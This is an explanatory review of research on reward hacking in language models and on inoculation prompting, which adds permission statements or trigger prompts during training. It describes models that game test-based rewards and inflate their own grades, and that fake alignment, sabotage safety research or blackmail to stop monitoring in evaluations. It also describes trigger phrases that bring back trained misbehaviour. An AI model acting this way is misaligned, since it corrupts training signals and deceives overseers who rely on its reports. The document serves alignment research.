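Developers can tell a language model what they want, whereas nobody told the mechanical bird that its engineer had lost interest in collage. They can add a sentence before every training task saying that a certain exploit is acceptable, reward the exploit exactly as before, and see whether the model turns out differently. If it does, the stated intent has affected the model itself, and not only how we classify its rewards.

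### Cheating with and without permission

Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, published an experiment of this kind in November 2025. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training. Automatic tests decided the reward, and a few tricks could make the tests report success when the program didn't work. Using such tricks is a form of reward hacking.

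The models had to know about the tricks first. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) either described the tricks in the system prompt (the instructions a model reads before a task) or first trained the model on invented articles and blog posts about them.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the models that learned to cheat also began to fake agreement with their training, sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals, although they had been rewarded only for passing tests. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow fault leads to bad behaviour in unrelated situations.

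The team then added a statement to the training prompt that cheating was acceptable. The models still cheated, but their other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90% on tests that didn't include the statement, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment*. By comparison, ordinary safety training on chat conversations removed the misbehaviour in chat but left up to 70% of it on some tests where the model carried out tasks as an agent.

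Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with a public model, Llama-3.3-70B, and 103 coding problems. The problems had incorrect tests, so a correct program would fail and cheating would be rewarded. When cheating was allowed, the prompt included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". A control group trained on a version without the loopholes.

The misalignment measure was the average of ten scores. Eight came from an automated auditor that put the model through 101 scenarios. The other two came from tests in which the model could blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system, or frame a colleague to expand its own role.

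| Training | Did the model learn to cheat? | Misalignment afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No loopholes | No | Low |
| Loopholes, no permission | Yes | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| Loopholes, with permission | Yes | About as low as in models that never cheated |
| Documents approving of cheating, then loopholes without permission | Yes | 0.37 to 0.55 |

Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, had less success. They trained four public models, all of which learned to cheat when the prompt described the tricks, but broader misbehaviour was inconsistent. Even in the four most misaligned of these runs, misbehaviour averaged only 4 to 6.4% across the tests, though it reached 14.8% in one model that had also trained on documents about the tricks. They tried six versions of the prompt on one small model, with one run each and no training on the documents. On two of the tests, misbehaviour was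 highest when the prompt encouraged or allowed cheating. This is only weak evidence against the effect of permission, since there was little misbehaviour to prevent. The runs also used a penalty for drifting from the original model, which may reduce misalignment, judging by later runs.

### What changed was the statement

In the experiments that worked, models were rewarded for roughly the same behaviour but told different things about it, and they acquired different dispositions. Reinforcing a trick evidently doesn't determine what other dispositions the learner acquires, but the collapse argument treated any trick that training had reinforced as a success.

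This doesn't directly test the intent account, because the developers changed what they told the model but may still have wanted the same thing. Anthropic presumably wants working programs with or without the extra sentence. If that wish determines what the reward stands for, the rewards for cheating were counterfeit in both conditions.

Permission is an unusual kind of statement because giving it can be enough to make something acceptable. A teacher who says "you may use your notes" has changed the rules of the exam, even if the teacher privately hopes that nobody will need them. If the prompt similarly sets the rules for a training task, a model that uses an exploit with permission has earned a genuine reward. The reward is the same number with or without permission, so the model has to learn the difference from the prompt.

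We can interpret the result in two ways. The first, the permission reading, is that the model registers whether it earned its reward legitimately. Human writing associates cheating with dishonesty, so a model rewarded for cheating becomes more like a dishonest person in general. Telling the model that the exploit is allowed breaks this association. Dubiński and colleagues attribute a similar explanation to MacDiarmid and colleagues.

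On the context reading, the model learns to misbehave when the sentence allowing the exploit is present. Testers leave that sentence out, so they see less misbehaviour. The model needn't have any sense of what is legitimate for this to happen.

### Inoculation without permission or reward

Two papers introduced the general technique, called inoculation prompting, in October 2025. Both had the model imitate example answers, without any reward.

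In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every example, the model later answered in English, often still in capitals. They also trained models on computer code with hidden security flaws, which usually causes emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during this training greatly reduced the misalignment, as did a prompt saying that the model's code often contained subtle errors. A similar prompt with no mention of errors didn't help.

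None of these sentences gives permission. Speaking Spanish doesn't require permission, and telling a model that it is evil hardly makes its conduct legitimate. Tan and colleagues suggest that the sentence makes the examples less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) puts this idea in mathematical form. It measures how far an instruction explains an answer:

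A = log P(answer | instruction) − log P(answer | neutral prompt)

Suppose a model gives a certain cheating answer 1% of the time after a neutral prompt and 50% of the time after an instruction to cheat. A is then log(0.5/0.01), or about 3.9. To make the answer 90% likely, training must raise its log probability by 4.5 after the neutral prompt but only by 0.6 after the instruction. The instruction accounts for the difference of 3.9. This is another example of explaining away, with the instruction in the same role as the bird's electrode.

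Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found some support for this in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title. In one of their four settings, they trained a model entirely on programs that passed the visible test but failed on other inputs. Asking for such programs during training made the model cheat less afterwards, while four unrelated instructions worked much worse. In four of five cases, prompts that brought out more of the bad behaviour before training tended to prevent more of it afterwards, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90.

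The fifth case fits less well. None of the prompts made the untrained model cheat, yet they still protected it. Perhaps the model learned early in training to connect the instruction with cheating, and the instruction then accounted for the later examples.

Wichers and colleagues started with a different theory, that the prompt makes the instructions match the behaviour that training reinforces, so the model never learns to disobey. In an online discussion, also titled *Inoculation prompting*, a member of the project says this is probably not how it works. The prompt seems to help by making the model behave worse than the training examples, so that training does not strengthen the bad behaviour.

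### Evidence for the context reading

If permission is what matters, rewording it shouldn't change the result. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, replaced a fixed inoculation prompt with many rewordings. In an experiment with examples of reward hacking, this removed most of the protection against emergent misalignment. Some irrelevant sentences, such as one telling the model that it was a perfume designer in New York, gave partial protection.

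Riché and Warncke don't conclude that context explains everything. The irrelevant sentences had the opposite effect in the Spanish experiment, and each result came from a single training run. They think inoculation, when it works well, mainly suppresses the unwanted trait. But a fixed sentence can also become a trigger for whatever the model learned alongside it.

Dubiński and colleagues looked for such triggers. They trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that told it to do so and to "handle every other input truthfully and helpfully." They then asked it about other subjects. When they included the training prompt, 21.6% of its answers were misaligned if the false answers in its training had come from another model, and 11.6% if it had produced them itself. The prompt allowed lies only about trivia, so a model that had simply understood the permission should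 have behaved well.

Prompts that mean the opposite of the inoculation prompt can also act as triggers. In another experiment, the training examples led a model to identify as Hitler, and the inoculation prompt told it to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Most of the inoculated models almost never claimed to be Hitler without a prompt, but often did when told never to adopt unexpected characters. The results varied greatly between training runs, and a different inoculation prompt produced far fewer triggers.

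*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found something similar with an invented word. After training, a prompt containing the word often triggered misbehaviour even when the rest of the prompt negated it. The model seems to have learned to respond more to the word than to the meaning of the prompt. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, take advantage of this by training with a new token and removing it before release, so that users can't easily bring the behaviour back. They found that the method hides the behaviour without deleting it.

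A prompt can trigger the trained behavior without resembling the wording of the training prompt. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on bad advice with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. A 7-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt. They then compared the model's internal state just before it answered each of many prompts with its state during training. The closer the match, the more the model misbehaved (a rank correlation of 0.89, against 0.67 for similarity of wording). The context that matters may therefore be a state inside the model, which could include something about permission, although we can't determine from a correlation whether it does.

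Permission may not be needed to suppress an unwanted trait. *Inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting* describes attaching a small trained component that already carries the trait, then removing it after training. This suppressed the trait more than prompts did, without telling the model what was acceptable.

### Evidence for the permission reading

Most of these experiments used imitation, but Anthropic's used reinforcement learning, in which its models learned from answers they had produced themselves after reasoning about the task. Dubiński and colleagues found that both the source of the answers and the reasoning matter. When they trained another model on false trivia answers and then restored the prompt, 18.4% of its answers were misaligned with the original training examples, but only 3.1% were when the examples included reasoning. Reasoning such as "the user wants an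 incorrect answer" might explain more fully why the lie is acceptable. Some of the drop came from the change of format, however, because examples with only empty reasoning markers lowered the rate to 6.3%.

Anthropic also tried adding permission to finished answers and training a model to imitate them, but this did not prevent the wider misbehaviour. Mallen, a co-author of the paper by Wichers and colleagues, points out that broad permission worked when Anthropic's models learned from their own attempts, whereas imitation needed prompts that described the particular fault. A model might take more account of permission when it acts on it. Alternatively, the model's own answers might already fit the prompt, which leaves less for training to change.

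Another result counts against a simple version of the context reading. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.3% or less, and that some protection remained when the prompt was present during testing. If the prompt were only a switch for bad behaviour, restoring it should have removed the protection. But the prompts in that study were meant to bring out a trait, so the remaining protection doesn't show that the models recognised they had permission.

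Jose and Stastny provide a more direct test. They trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. Afterwards the model spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debate and approved of its own cheating. On the permission reading, this belief should have protected it from misalignment. Instead, all four runs with the documents ended with more misalignment than any of the five runs without them, the clearest separation possible with so few runs (p = 0.008).

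The belief may have been too shallow to matter. The documents also raised the model's score on the blackmail test before any reinforcement learning, so they may have strengthened the connection between cheating and bad conduct they were supposed to break. In another test, Jose and Stastny used documents to connect reward hacking with a preference for judging acts by their consequences. Models trained on these documents did show more of that preference after they learned to cheat. So documents can affect what a model learns from later rewards, at least when they create a new association instead of opposing an old one.

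The context reading seems to explain the imitation experiments better. For reinforcement learning, the evidence doesn't yet favour either reading. Inoculation prompting has limits under either reading. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* (Jose, 2026) reports that simple prompts that work in toy experiments don't scale, and *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* found that inoculated models rarely learned to correct a user's false claim.

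### The same words from different people

To separate the readings, we would have to change whether cheating is legitimate and almost nothing else. One way would be to vary who allows it. Each coding task could come with two notes, one from the model's developers and one from a stranger with no authority over the task. One note allows cheating and the other forbids it. In half of the training runs the developers allow cheating, and in the other half the stranger does. Both groups of models read the same sentences with the names swapped.

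The experimenters would reward cheating equally in both groups and keep rewording the notes so that no fixed phrase could become a trigger. They would also need to match how often the two versions of the notes make the model cheat before training. Otherwise, if the model obeys its developers more readily than strangers, cheating would be less surprising in one group, and that alone might protect the model. A third group would train with irrelevant notes. The experimenters would then test all the models on unrelated tasks that gave them a chance to deceive or sabotage.

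| Comparison | If the model registers permission | If it only learns a context |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' permission against the stranger's, tested without notes | Less misbehaviour after the developers' permission | About the same |
| The developers' permission restored during an unrelated task | Still behaves well | Misbehaves |
| Training with irrelevant notes | No protection | Some protection |

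The first comparison is the most important, because the other two partly repeat what researchers have already tried with imitation. The results might also be mixed. For example, the developers' permission might protect better than the stranger's but still act as a trigger when it reappeared. In that case the model would be sensitive to legitimacy but would also have tied some of its behaviour to the notes.

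Even clear evidence for the permission reading wouldn't show that the model thinks about its reward. The model might have learned from human writing that people who break rules in one place tend to break them elsewhere, while people who follow a rule they dislike don't, and that would be enough for authority to affect its behavior.

### When a model marks its own work

The inoculation experiments changed the wording of the prompt but not the reward. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) changed the reward instead. Two groups of models received the same prompt, which told them to answer a question and then grade their answer from 0 to 1. For one group, the grade was the reward. For the other, the grade had no effect and the reward came from an outside measure of quality. A third group received the outside reward and gave no grades.

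They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: single-digit arithmetic, judging whether a film review was positive, and summarising a news story in one sentence. The outside measure for the summaries was how closely their wording matched a reference summary.

Suppose honest work earns at most r < 1 on average, and the model can always give itself a grade of 1. Giving itself that grade then earns at least 1 − r more than honest work, whatever the quality of the answer, so the grade should rise. If honest summaries earn 0.2 on average, the gain is 0.8.

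Llama's summaries followed this prediction closely. When Llama's own grades set the reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while measured quality stayed at about 0.05. With an outside reward, reward and quality were both about 0.20. For film reviews, which had a clear right answer, the gap between grades and quality was much smaller, at about 0.20. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about 75% of the answers right, so a model can learn to do both.

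The models also overrated their summaries when the grades had no effect on reward. The average gap between their grades and the outside measure was about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grades were the reward. Some of the smaller gap may come from the outside measure, because a good summary can score badly if it uses different words from the reference. But the prompt was the same in both conditions, so the extra inflation came from connecting the grade to the reward.

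Once a model gives nearly every summary the top grade, that grade is very poor evidence that a summary is good, just as the bird's signal is poor evidence when the electrode is on. The reward has also become counterfeit by the causal account's dependence test, because a worse summary would have received an equally high reward.

If reward shapes a learner in the way Turner describes, this can happen without the model wanting a high grade or knowing that it is cheating. The reward also strengthened whatever summaries came with the high grades, whether the summaries were good or bad, which may be why quality stayed low. Africa and Ting warn that separating grades from rewards might not be enough for more capable models. A model that expected people to use its grades when deciding whether to release it could have a reason to inflate them even if they never affected its reward.
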